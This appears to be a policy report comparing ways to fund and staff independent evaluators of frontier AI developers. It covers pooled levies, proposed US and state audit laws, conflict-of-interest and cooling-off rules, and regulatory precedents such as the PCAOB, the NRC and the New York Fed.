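
| | METR | Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Donations, plus free tokens from developers | Anthropic pays directly |
| Choice of evaluator | Anthropic invites METR, which can refuse | Anthropic hires Accenture, which can refuse |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team, with exceptions | Employee-like access planned, but narrower than METR's in October |
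| Right to publish | Anthropic can't block a report but can remove protected information | Narrower than METR's in October |
| If Anthropic ends the arrangement | METR loses access and perhaps free tokens | Accenture loses access and fees |

METR is better placed than Accenture to leave if Anthropic treats it badly, because it could withdraw its staff and explain why without losing a fee. Accenture would lose its fee, and a public quarrel might damage its much larger business of helping companies adopt Claude. A threat to resign gives an evaluator some influence over a company that wants outside approval, but only if the company believes the threat.

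An AI company can still choose its evaluator when donors fund the work. Anthropic, for example, could invite a nonprofit known for lenient evaluations and truthfully say that it had paid nothing. Donors could also stop funding the work, whereas a developer that needs an auditor's approval has to keep paying for audits.

Illinois will soon make it harder for developers to avoid outside evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues report that a state law enacted in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits covering catastrophic risks, starting in 2028. California's new system for approving evaluators doesn't require developers to use one. Under the Illinois law, a developer that falls out with its auditor will still need an audit the next year, but it can look for an auditor it likes better unless someone else makes the choice.

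## Ways of paying for evaluators compared

Anthropic chose both METR and Accenture as evaluators, but it pays only one of them. Choosing an evaluator and paying it are separate decisions, so a rule that covers only one can leave the company in control.

### Six sources of money

Evaluators get their money in six main ways, which differ in who can punish them for an unwelcome finding.

| Source | Who sets the sum | Who can withhold it | Who chooses the evaluator | After an unwelcome finding |
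|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | Legislature | Legislature, every year | Government | Politicians can cut the next budget |
| Multi-year public funding | Legislature and ministers | The same people, mainly at renewal | Government | Politicians have to wait longer to cut the money |
| User fee | Legislature, often after talks with industry | Legislature, but no single company | The law | The company still owes the fee, but industry can seek easier terms later |
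| Compulsory pooled levy | Public body, under a legal formula | Legislature, but no single company | Fund administrator | The company keeps paying and can't replace the evaluator |
| Direct payment | Company and evaluator | Company | Company | The company can hire someone else |
| Donations | Donors | Donors | Usually the company that grants access | Donors can stop giving, and the company can end access |

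Politicians may be able to influence a public evaluator without cutting its budget. The American center lost its new director and reportedly had to stop publishing evaluations in a year when Congress left its appropriation unchanged.

The law requires companies to pay both user fees and pooled levies. A user fee goes to the body that reviews the company, so the industry has a reason to bargain over the service it gets, as drug companies do with the FDA. A levy instead goes to a third party, which can pay any qualified evaluator.

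A company can pay an evaluator directly without choosing the evaluator itself. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a firm it regulates to undergo a review by an independent "skilled person". According to Kalkar and colleagues, either the authority or the firm may appoint the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. An AI regulator could use the same power for occasional reviews without setting up a fund.

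A company can also give up control of the money in advance. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta pays for it through an irrevocable trust that started with $130 million for six years. Meta can't take back what it has put in, and it can't end a board member's contract without the trustees' consent. But the board relies on Meta to refill the trust, so as the money runs down, it has more reason to worry about offending the company.

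None of these arrangements gives an evaluator access to an unwilling company. A pooled fund could hire METR, for example, but the law would also have to require the developer to give METR access.

### Compulsory and shared funding in practice

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies. Those companies, along with securities brokers and dealers, must fund it through an "accounting support fee". A public company's share depends on its market value, and a company that doesn't pay faces legal action. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors. The PCAOB is therefore a good model for funding re-checks of evaluators' work, but it doesn't show how a fund would assign the evaluators.

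The support fee has protected the PCAOB from companies better than from politics. A levy like this can secure an evaluator's income while leaving its leaders open to dismissal. The SEC approves the board's budget and appoints its members. In 2021, after a change of president, it removed the board's chairman, William Duhnke. His successor, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chairman. House Republicans also tried that year to abolish the PCAOB and move its work into the SEC, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the plan didn't belong in the budget bill.

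The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from some activities that Congress excludes. It bills companies by the hour for reviews and inspections, and covers most other costs with annual fees. Congress still decides how much the agency may spend. Hourly billing gives applicants a reason to resent a thorough review, because every additional question costs them money.

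The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 limited the NRC's hourly rate for companies seeking to build advanced reactors to the direct cost of staff, which leaves somebody else to cover the overheads. This helps new companies that can't easily afford a long review, but it also shows how a government can use fees to favor an industry it wants to grow. An executive order in May 2025 went further and required the NRC to set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions, enforced by caps on the hourly fees it could recover. The regulator would then lose money on a review that ran over, even if it took longer because the design raised difficult safety questions.

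An AI evaluator could avoid both problems by charging a fee set by law before testing starts. The developer would pay the same amount however many questions the testers asked, and the testers would lose nothing by continuing. The fund would need a reserve for evaluations that cost more than expected.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor vehicle industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, a mix of public and private money, to study the health effects of air pollution. One committee selects the research and another reviews the results, both independently of the sponsors.

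This arrangement has produced findings that industry didn't want. When the EPA set stricter limits on fine particles in the air in 1997, it relied on two large studies linking the particles to earlier deaths, and industry groups challenged those studies. The institute commissioned a reanalysis, which largely confirmed the original results in 2000. One case can't show how the institute's sponsors affect its work in general, but here its committees did not protect the industry, even though a great deal of money was at stake.

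The institute may be strong partly because its sponsors have opposing interests. A result that suits car makers may trouble the EPA, and the institute needs both to trust it. A joint AI fund would lack this balance if the government were as eager as the developers to see new models released.

### A fund that assigns evaluators

The pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would pay independent verification organizations (IVOs), private evaluators that a public authority licenses or designates. It would work as follows:

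1. A law would make companies pay in advance and let the authorities collect unpaid bills. A publicly accountable body would approve the fund's budget and fees.
2. The fund's administrator would charge each company according to the work it was likely to create. The charge would reflect the number of model families, major changes to them, and the difficulty of the evaluation, with a sliding scale for firms of different sizes.
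3. The administrator would divide the money between evaluations, a protected reserve, shared methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and running costs. The reserve would pay for repeat tests and responses to incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto that work.
4. An oversight body would decide which organizations qualified as IVOs. The administrator would sit within this body but have its own governance, with no role for companies or IVOs.
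5. Qualified IVOs would bid for each evaluation with a plan that named the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they would need. A committee whose members served fixed terms would oversee the choice, comparing prices only among bids that were technically good enough.
6. The company could object to the chosen IVO by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification. It could not pick the replacement.
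7. The administrator would pay the IVO for reaching agreed milestones, without needing to see its findings. The IVO would earn no extra money for a favorable result or for finding more failures.

The company and the oversight body would both receive the full report. An IVO could also conclude that it had too little evidence to judge, which would stop a company from passing by withholding information.

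The fund resembles the reforms that made pollution audits more accurate in Gujarat, since the evaluated company would no longer control who evaluates it or how they are paid, and the reserve would allow re-checks. But Gujarat assigned auditors at random, while this committee would use its judgement. An IVO that wanted more work would therefore have a reason to please the committee instead of the company. A government with influence over the committee could favor IVOs whose conclusions it liked. A lottery among bids that met the technical standard would reduce this risk, but it would sometimes pass over the best team.

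The proposal would also cover much more than frontier models. Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to examine AI tools in settings such as schools and hiring, because everyday harms are more common than catastrophes. That priority is reasonable, but it would leave a fund with a fixed budget less to spend on testing for rare, severe dangers. Kalkar and colleagues work for organizations in the evaluation field, which could gain business from a broad scope. They acknowledge that many of the institutions the fund would need, including the administrator and the oversight body, don't yet exist or have no mandate for this work.

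### What the laws require

American lawmakers have adopted independent evaluation but not the fund. Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety duties on large AI developers, and its annual audits go further than the other two states' rules, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start in 2028 and apply to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

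The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the governor signed it, bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but may not make the payment depend on the audit's result.

The bill doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer would surely count, but a commercial partnership might not. A firm like Accenture, which earns money by helping customers adopt Anthropic's products, could perhaps argue that it had no such interest.

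The same bill would make large developers pay a pro rata share of the state's costs of administering the law. Illinois would therefore fund its own officials through a compulsory levy, but developers would still pay the auditors, who do most of the detailed checking. The developer would also decide what to remove from the published audit report, although it would have to describe and justify the deletions. Fines would be capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

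SB 813, which the governor signed on September 9, 2026, creates California's voluntary system and gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an IVO's operations or management depend on the company it assesses. The company may pay the IVO at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The IVO must report relevant changes in its funding each year. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so AI companies will have a say in how California defines independence from them. CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed a law creating a register of AI auditors with its own independence standards.

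In May 2026, Connecticut approved a pilot that lets the state select up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against its own standards. Participation is voluntary for companies. Kalkar and colleagues report that a verified company can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases, so companies have a financial reason to seek a pass. Their summary of the law mentions the IVOs' expertise but no test of financial independence.

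Congress has two related proposals, neither of which is law. Obernolte and Trahan released the broader one, a draft called the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. In July they turned one part of it into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

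The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same financial test as Illinois for annual audits of large developers. The very largest would also have to retain a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that this would affect about five companies.

To get a license, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the whole AI industry, which is a stricter test than independence from one client. It would also have to report its sources of income. But if its main customers were those five companies, it's hard to see how it could be financially independent of the industry. The bill leaves the details to regulations.

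Other parts of the FRONTIER Act would make leniency riskier for IVOs. An IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't keep a bad report from officials. The government could check the findings by ordering another assessment. It would have to revoke an IVO's license if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless the developer had ignored the IVO's warnings. However, the bill would shield IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, which would remove one possible penalty for a false pass.

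An under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary would issue and revoke the licenses. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates this post. An IVO might therefore worry about losing its license if its findings embarrassed the administration. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report to Congress each year on IVOs' independence from the AI industry, but not on their independence from the government.

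The Great American AI Act draft would give the licensing job to the American center instead, and would let it revoke licenses for "material failures of independence". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* says the center could collect fees from IVOs and large developers on top of its $100 million a year. For three years, the draft would also override state laws on developing AI models, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says could include the state laws on frontier developers. If Congress passed the draft before 2028, the first compulsory audit in Illinois might never take place.

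### Safeguards when the company pays

All the audit requirements in these laws and bills let developers choose their evaluators, and most of them explicitly allow developers to pay the evaluators directly. For now, rules that make direct payment safer may matter more than the design of a fund.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors be required to disclose their financial relationships. It also recommends standard terms of engagement, which would stop a company from choosing whichever auditor accepted the least access or the weakest right to publish. The company could still choose the auditor with the most forgiving staff. People moving between auditing and the industry, in either direction, would face a cooling-off period. The paper calls for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and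 for a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, that could revoke accreditation.

Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators, including METR. Strict accreditation rules might benefit them by keeping out new competitors, but would also limit what their own organizations could do.

Kalkar and colleagues would also ban IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. American law already bars financial auditors from selling their clients certain other services, which could earn them more than the audit.

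Another safeguard would be to limit the share of an evaluator's revenue that can come from one client. The international ethics code for accountants sets a warning level at 15% of a firm's fees from any one audit client of major public interest. A firm that stays above that level for five years must normally resign as the client's auditor.

This limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI. If an evaluator worked only for five developers, its largest client would supply at least 20% of its revenue. To get below 15%, it would need at least seven clients or income from other work. A strict limit would therefore favor large, diversified firms over specialists. Accenture as a whole could meet it easily, but its much smaller subsidiary Faculty might not. The limit would be more useful if it applied to the part of the firm that does the work and determines the evaluators' pay and promotion.

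### A levy on five developers

Suppose a government raised £66 million a year, the British institute's budget, from five developers in proportion to their AI revenue, and the largest, A, earned 40% of the total revenue.

| Developer | Share of revenue | Levy | If A refuses and the others make up the difference | With a 30% limit on any payer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | £26.4m | £0 | £19.8m |
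| B | 25% | £16.5m | £27.5m | £19.25m |
| C | 20% | £13.2m | £22.0m | £15.4m |
| D | 10% | £6.6m | £11.0m | £7.7m |
| E | 5% | £3.3m | £5.5m | £3.85m |

If the payments were voluntary, A could remove 40% of the evaluator's budget by refusing to pay. The other four could make up the difference, but their bills would rise by two-thirds and B would have to pay more than A had. B might then refuse as well, leaving C, D and E to pay almost three times their original amounts. The evaluator could foresee this before it published anything about A, so A might never need to make a threat.

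Under a compulsory levy, A would owe the £26.4 million whatever the evaluator found. If A refused to pay, a reserve of £33 million (half a year's budget) could cover its contribution for 15 months while the government went to court.

The penalty for refusing to pay a levy has to be large enough to make developers pay. The FRONTIER Act would charge a developer $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, for not paying its registration fee. A fine of this size would do little to enforce A's levy. But the bill also forbids large developers from developing or operating a frontier model without paying the fee, which would be a much stronger incentive.

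Limiting any payer's share to 30% would save A £6.6 million and raise everyone else's bill by about 17%. The limit would do little to prevent threats under compulsory rules, because A couldn't lawfully withhold the money. It would reduce the loss of funding if A left the country's market and stopped owing the levy. A government that badly wanted A's products might lower the levy to keep A from leaving, so even a compulsory system would leave the largest developer with some influence.

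The developers could afford to pay, since the whole £66 million is less than half of what Anthropic alone expects to invest each year, on average, in its partnership with Accenture.

### Objections to a levy

Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers should pay for verification because they profit from their products and know the most about the risks. Companies could pass some of the cost on to their customers, but with a levy, taxpayers who don't use the products still wouldn't have to pay.

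Depending on its formula, a levy could entrench large firms by adding to their smaller rivals' costs. If the five developers split the £66 million equally, each would pay £13.2 million, which is four times what E owes under the proportional levy. Charging by workload could have a similar effect, because testing a dangerous model costs about the same whether its developer is large or small. A sliding scale based on revenue avoids this, though large developers would then subsidize tests of their competitors' models.

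A threshold could exempt the smallest companies from paying. The FRONTIER Act's requirement for a licensed IVO would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. But a small company could then build a dangerous model without paying for any evaluation. The fund could still pay to test that model with other companies' contributions, as long as the law based the right to test on the model's abilities instead of on who had paid.

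Critics might also worry that companies will expect something in return for paying. Drug companies negotiate promises from the FDA, but the securities industry gets none from the SEC. A levy would be more like the SEC's fees if a formula set the payments and a separate body set the evaluator's goals. Companies could comment on those goals like anyone else, but the evaluator's income wouldn't depend on their agreement.

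The last objection is that a legislature may let its share of the funding shrink once industry money is available, as happened at the FDA. The Great American AI Act draft could have the same result, because it would give the American center both an appropriation and the power to charge fees.

A legislature could commit to paying a fixed share of the total instead of a fixed amount. If taxpayers supplied a third of the £66 million, they would pay £22 million, and A's share of the whole budget would fall from 40% to about 27%. But the commitment could backfire if it worked like the FDA's rule, which stops the agency from collecting fees when public funding falls too low. Each pound that a hostile legislature cut would then cost the evaluator another two pounds in levies. It would be safer to let the evaluator keep collecting the levy even if the legislature broke its commitment.

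## Rules on hiring, secondment and leaving compared

A compulsory levy can stop developers from using money to influence an evaluator, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest of a tester who owns shares in a developer or hopes to work for one. Staffing rules can reduce such conflicts, though they can also drive away people who are already hard to recruit.

### Pay and the pool of applicants

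Higher public pay narrows the gap between a tester's salary and a company's offer. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) contributes 28.97% of an employee's base salary to their pension, according to AISI's *Careers*. Raising base salary by £10,000 therefore costs it almost £2,900 more than raising the talent allowance for technical staff by the same amount, so allowances are the cheaper way to compete for staff.

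The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, whereas the European AI Office can hire only EU citizens. A larger pool of candidates makes it easier to find experts who have never worked for a frontier developer. But some jobs need a security clearance, and even the lower levels usually require two years of recent residence in Britain.

### Shares that are hard to sell

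Researchers who join an institute from a publicly traded developer can sell their shares before they start testing. A private developer can restrict who buys its shares, so its former employees may have to wait for a sale that the company organizes. In that case, the developer controls when they become financially independent of it.

Suppose a tester on £145,000 a year still owns £1 million of shares in her old employer. A report that lowered their value by 2% would cost her £20,000, or nearly 14% of her salary. A harsh report on a rival might raise the value of her shares, so barring her from testing her old employer's models wouldn't fully remove the conflict of interest.

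American law makes it a crime for federal employees to work on matters that directly affect their own financial interests. An exemption covers holdings of up to $15,000 in publicly traded companies, but not in private ones. Employees who have to sell can apply to postpone the capital gains tax, but this doesn't help them find a buyer.

If officials fix the sale price of a tester's shares on the day she starts, as they did for Ian Hogarth, someone else must bear the risk that the shares fall. The government could buy them, but it would then own part of a company it tests. If nobody else will buy them, the tester could do research that doesn't involve judging any company until she can sell.

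A developer might also let a departing employee keep shares that she would normally forfeit. She could feel grateful to the developer even if she sold them at once. US ethics rules partly address this. A federal employee who received an extraordinary payment of more than $10,000 from a former employer on her way into government must normally stay out of matters involving that employer for two years.

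Rules on shares also need enforcement. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) investigated staff of the nuclear regulator for violating its ban on certain securities. An AI safety institute could ask staff for brokerage records, but shares in private companies may not appear in them, so it might also need written confirmation from the developer.

### Recusal and shared decisions

A tester who owns no shares in her old company may still have friends there or want her past work to look good. For their first year, US federal employees should normally stay out of matters involving a former employer if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, though the agency can make exceptions.

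This rule limits small teams more than large ones. If a team has six cybersecurity specialists, two from each of three developers, four can still test any one developer's models. But if the only virologist came from OpenAI, nobody is left to run the biology tests on OpenAI's models. She could still help design tests for all developers, and a specialist from another institute could run and score the tests on OpenAI's models.

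An institute can also require two people to agree before it ends a test or clears a summary for publication. This works best if they used to work for different employers and record their views separately. Otherwise the second person's agreement could become a formality, like the supervisors' approval of junior patent examiners' decisions.

### Secondment in both directions

A secondment is a temporary posting, after which the person returns to their original employer. That employer usually keeps them on its payroll, and the host may repay some or all of the cost. An institute can use secondments to bring in people who would not take a permanent government job.

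In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies exchange staff with universities, state and local governments, tribal governments, federally funded research centers and some nonprofits. A posting can last two years and be extended by up to two more. The two organizations negotiate who pays. Incoming staff must follow federal conflict-of-interest rules. Federal employees posted elsewhere under the Act must agree to work for the government afterwards for as long as they were away. The Act doesn't cover for-profit companies, so the American center couldn't use it to borrow a researcher from OpenAI.

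British departments can take secondees from companies. Secondees remain employees of their company but must follow civil service standards of conduct, and the department decides how to manage any conflict of interest. Protection against such conflicts therefore depends heavily on the terms of each secondment.

| Posting | Usual payer | Returns to | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| University to institute | University, often with repayment | University | Research grants or consulting work from developers |
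| Another agency to institute | Home agency, sometimes with repayment | Home agency | That agency's own plans for AI |
| Developer to institute | Developer, sometimes with repayment | Developer | Judging her own employer or its rivals |
| Institute to developer | Institute | Institute | Hope of a job, and closeness to colleagues there |

A secondee from an AI developer has a stronger conflict of interest than an SEC lawyer who hopes to join a law firm, because she already knows which company will employ her next. Like Boeing's delegates, she does a public job while a company controls her career. The conflict would remain even if the institute reimbursed the developer for her salary. If she earned £145,000 in salary and £400,000 a year in shares, the reimbursement would cover only about 27% of her pay.

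An employee on secondment from an AI company shouldn't test her employer's models. She also shouldn't test its rivals' models, because her employer would benefit from harsh findings about them and from any trade secrets she learned. She could still help in other ways, such as teaching the institute's staff how her company's software works.

A university researcher's conflicts of interest are usually easier to manage. If she has a grant from a developer, she can declare it and stay out of that company's tests. An official from another agency has little reason to please developers, but that agency may want to buy a model or attract AI investment.

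An institute could also send its own testers to a developer for a few months to learn how it trains models, while continuing to pay them. The secondment agreement could bar the developer from hiring them for a year after they return. Someone else should reach the verdict on the developer's next model, but the returning testers should brief the team, because excluding them completely would waste most of what they learned.

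### Long postings inside companies

Embedded evaluators also work inside a developer, but their job is to judge it while they are there. Kalkar and colleagues argue that growing acceptance of this arrangement already exposes independent evaluation to capture. The arrangement has a longer history in banks and nuclear plants.

In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, William Dudley, asked the finance professor David Beim to investigate why the bank had failed to prevent the financial crisis. ProPublica reports that Beim interviewed dozens of employees, including a supervisor who told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." He found a culture of deference in which examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses and layers of managers watered down findings.

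The New York Fed typically tried to move examiners every few years. If that supervisor was right, rotation came far too late to help. His remark isn't a measurement, but either way, moving examiners between banks wouldn't fix the main problem Beim described, because it was inside the New York Fed.

Beim recommended hiring examiners willing to speak up. In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance, and placed her inside Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no proper policy on conflicts of interest. Her boss spent much of a 40-minute meeting trying to change her mind, and the New York Fed fired her the following week, after seven months.

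Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. She said the New York Fed fired her for standing by her finding, while it said the only reason was her performance. Some colleagues had found her abrasive. A judge dismissed her lawsuit without ruling on the merits, so it remains unclear why she lost her job.

The recordings are better evidence of how examiners saw their relationship with the bank. After questioning Goldman about a deal with Banco Santander, one examiner worried that pressing too hard would discourage the bank from disclosing similar deals. The law already required Goldman to provide information when asked, but examiners who don't know what to request still depend on the bank's goodwill.

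Segarra had worked at banks, including Citigroup, while Michael Silva, who led the team at Goldman, had been at the New York Fed since 1992. A rule against hiring from industry would have excluded Segarra, the more confrontational of the two. But Silva wasn't simply protecting Goldman. He considered the Santander deal "legal but shady", and the New York Fed's top lawyer had warned him against claiming powers it didn't have.

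Segarra offered to accept being overruled once she had submitted her findings. AI evaluators could adopt a similar rule that lets managers overrule a tester but requires them to keep the tester's original conclusion and their own reasons on file.

### Rotating nuclear inspectors

The NRC has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since 1978, originally for no more than three years at one plant. Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, explains that the agency raised the limit to five years in 1981, when it was struggling to recruit and keep inspectors. It then planned to try a seven-year limit, partly to save $1.75 million in moving costs. In September 2025 the commission approved a ten-year limit because it still had trouble filling the posts, according to Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*.

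Staffing and money drove these changes, not evidence that long stays were harmless. Callan believed that the five-year limit had helped inspectors stay objective, but cited only past experience. The commission told its staff to study how the latest changes affect recruitment and retention, but didn't ask them to study whether the changes affect objectivity.

The limit may have affected few inspectors. In November 1997, resident inspectors had been at their current plant for an average of 1.4 years, and senior resident inspectors for 2.1. Their full stays would have been longer, but many probably left well before five years. In fiscal 1997, 22% of inspectors left the program. The job also burdens families, because inspectors live near their plants. Hanson (2025) pointed out in *Commissioner Hanson’s Comments on SECY-25-0042* that the seven-year limit forced them to move at least that often.

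The NRC also uses cheaper safeguards. In the 1980s, it started assigning more than one inspector to most plants. Resident inspectors must spend at least a week a year inspecting another site (NRC, 2026). They must disclose existing relationships with plant staff, and the agency discourages them from joining social activities with those staff (NRC, *Resident Inspector Program*, 2022).

In 2025 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission missed its target for inspectors' "objectivity through diverse experience", which it blamed on a government shutdown. Meeting the target wouldn't show that inspectors' findings were fair, because experience at other plants may help inspectors be fair but doesn't guarantee it.

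In 1983 Congress's auditors recommended that the NRC replace compulsory moves with case-by-case decisions based on each inspector's circumstances, including whether the plant's record called for continuity or "a fresh look". This would keep more expertise, but a manager could use it to move an inspector who had become inconvenient. Requiring the manager to give written reasons would make that harder.

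AI evaluators could rotate by model instead of by year. A new person could lead the assessment of each major model after working alongside the previous lead for about three months, the usual handover for NRC inspectors. The previous lead could then do research or test open-weight models. Sending that person straight to a rival developer would bring a fresh view but would risk exposing one company's secrets to the other.

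### Job talks and the Clifford case

Job negotiations can turn a general hope of working in industry into a conflict of interest involving a particular company. US rules require officials to recuse themselves during these negotiations, according to Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*. An AI tester should tell her manager when talks begin rather than waiting until she accepts an offer. Because there are so few AI developers, she may also need to stop testing the company's rivals.

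A developer could abuse this rule by approaching a strict tester about a job to get her removed from its evaluation. The institute could prevent this by having staff disclose every approach but letting them stay on the evaluation if they turn it down.

Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic in 2026 shows how disclosure and recusal can fall short for a senior official. Clifford had advised the prime minister on AI and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which invests public money in high-risk research. ARIA funds AI work and could affect Anthropic's business, though it doesn't evaluate AI itself.

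According to McDonald (2026), the minister responsible for ARIA, officials learned on July 31 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. In August they agreed that he could remain chair if he recused himself from decisions that might benefit the company. There were also safeguards against using ARIA's information to Anthropic's advantage. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that his new job covered the company's dealings with governments outside North America.

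The arrangement collapsed within days of becoming public on September 2. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote on September 4 that holding both roles created "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford decided to resign on September 6. He presented this as his own choice, but The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out.

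Disclosure gave officials a month to prepare, but Parliament had no warning. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked the government to explain the safeguards and publish its assessment. Publishing both with the appointment would have let outsiders point out weaknesses before Clifford started.

The government let Clifford stay until November 6 on stricter terms. He had to stay out of decisions about the wider AI sector that could disproportionately benefit Anthropic. ARIA couldn't agree any partnership with the company and had to report to the department every two weeks. The change may have been a response to criticism, but it also addressed a gap in the earlier terms, since funding research on cheaper AI chips, for example, could help Anthropic even if nobody mentioned the company. Much of ARIA's work involves AI,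 so a chair who stepped out of every discussion of it would miss a large part of the job.

Resigning ended Clifford's influence over ARIA's future decisions, but he still knew what he had learned there. He also held both roles for about two months. A cooling-off period would have prevented the overlap and made his information less current. If he had left ARIA on July 31 and waited six months, he would have joined Anthropic at the end of January 2027. There is no evidence that he misused information or favored Anthropic.

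Onwurah also asked whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal, and McDonald replied without setting a threshold. A reasonable test is how much of the job the person would have to give up. A tester can leave the testing of one company's model to a colleague and continue with the rest of her work, but the head of an institute can't lead it without dealing with its priorities, budget and relations with developers.

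### What cooling-off rules do

Most US cooling-off rules limit what former officials can say to the government, not where they can work. Maskell (2014), in *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws for Federal Personnel*, notes narrow exceptions for bank examiners and procurement officials. A bank's senior examiner can't take a paid job there for a year after leaving, if she had that role for at least two months of her last year. This job ban is a closer model for AI testers than a limit on lobbying, because a developer would usually hire them for their technical skills.

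The best evidence on how limits on leaving affect federal staff is *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023), which uses the pay records of 22 million federal employees. Staff whose base pay reaches a threshold, $172,400 in 2021, can't contact their former agency on someone else's behalf for a year after leaving. In 33 agencies, an unusually large number of staff earned just under the threshold. The researchers estimate that 49% of staff in those agencies respond to the rule, giving up an average of $6,400 in pay to avoid it.

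The SEC was exempt until 2013, and this pattern appeared there only after the exemption ended, which makes it hard to attribute to ordinary pay scales. The size of the effect is less certain. A draft by Kalmenovitz and colleagues from three months earlier estimated that 31% of staff responded and that they gave up $11,000.

After the rule was applied to the SEC, lawyers above the threshold increased their enforcement activity, which suggests that the prospect of outside jobs had made them more lenient. The earlier study of SEC lawyers mostly found no such leniency, but both findings could be right because that study couldn't detect when lawyers were lenient by not bringing cases.

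Kalmenovitz and colleagues then used a model to estimate the effects of other policies. Their summary, *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023), gives these results:

| Change in policy | Leniency | Supply of public sector workers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the one-year limit | +1.7% | +0.2% |
| Extend it to two years | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| Double the chance of catching and reprimanding leniency | −50% | −4.1% |

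Better detection would lose the government more recruits in total than a longer limit on contact, but it would reduce leniency about three times as much for each recruit lost. These predictions are for the federal government as a whole, and no agency has tested them. A ban on taking the job would probably deter more applicants than a limit on contact.

A restriction that applies only above a certain salary gives people a reason to keep their pay below it, and Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that congressional staff do this to avoid a one-year ban on contact. A British rule tied to base salary could also miss AI testers who receive much of their pay as an allowance. A rule based on which models a person recently tested would be harder to avoid.

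Research on politicians suggests that cooling-off rules can discourage people from entering public service. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) compared US states that adopted such laws at different times. The laws cut the share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year by 3.9 percentage points, from 6.1%. But the number of new candidates per race also fell by 0.14, or about 15%, from an average of 0.92. Sitting legislators became more likely to run again.

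Elections can become less competitive when legislators stay longer, but an institute that keeps losing experienced testers might welcome longer stays. A law that delays lobbying careers may also leave people who want to lobby with little reason to become legislators, while testers under a similar rule could still move to a university or a nonprofit.

Other work that Fisman and colleagues cite is mixed on whether these rules improve decisions. One study found that limits on officials who issue municipal bonds led to simpler bonds, which suggests that the banks selling them had less influence. Another found that limits on utility regulators had little effect on electricity prices. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that the rules should vary with the agency and the person's new role, which fits these results.

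### The price of a paid cooling-off period

Suppose a developer offers £500,000 a year to a tester who earns £145,000. The offer is modest compared with the multimillion-dollar packages some British testers have reportedly turned down. Suppose also that the institute bars her from joining the developer for six or twelve months and keeps paying her salary during that time.

Suppose also that the institute has 100 testers who each stay four years, so 25 leave every year and ten of them join developers. The six-month rule deters enough applicants to leave two posts empty for a year, and the twelve-month rule leaves five empty. If a year of testing is worth £290,000 to the public, twice the tester's salary, each empty post loses the public a net £145,000 after subtracting the unpaid salary.

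| | Six months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Salary paid to one leaver | £72,500 | £145,000 |
| Company pay she misses | £250,000 | £500,000 |
| Her net loss | £177,500 | £355,000 |
| Yearly salary for ten leavers | £725,000 | £1,450,000 |
| Yearly net loss from empty posts | £290,000 | £725,000 |
| Total yearly cost to the public | £1,015,000 | £2,175,000 |

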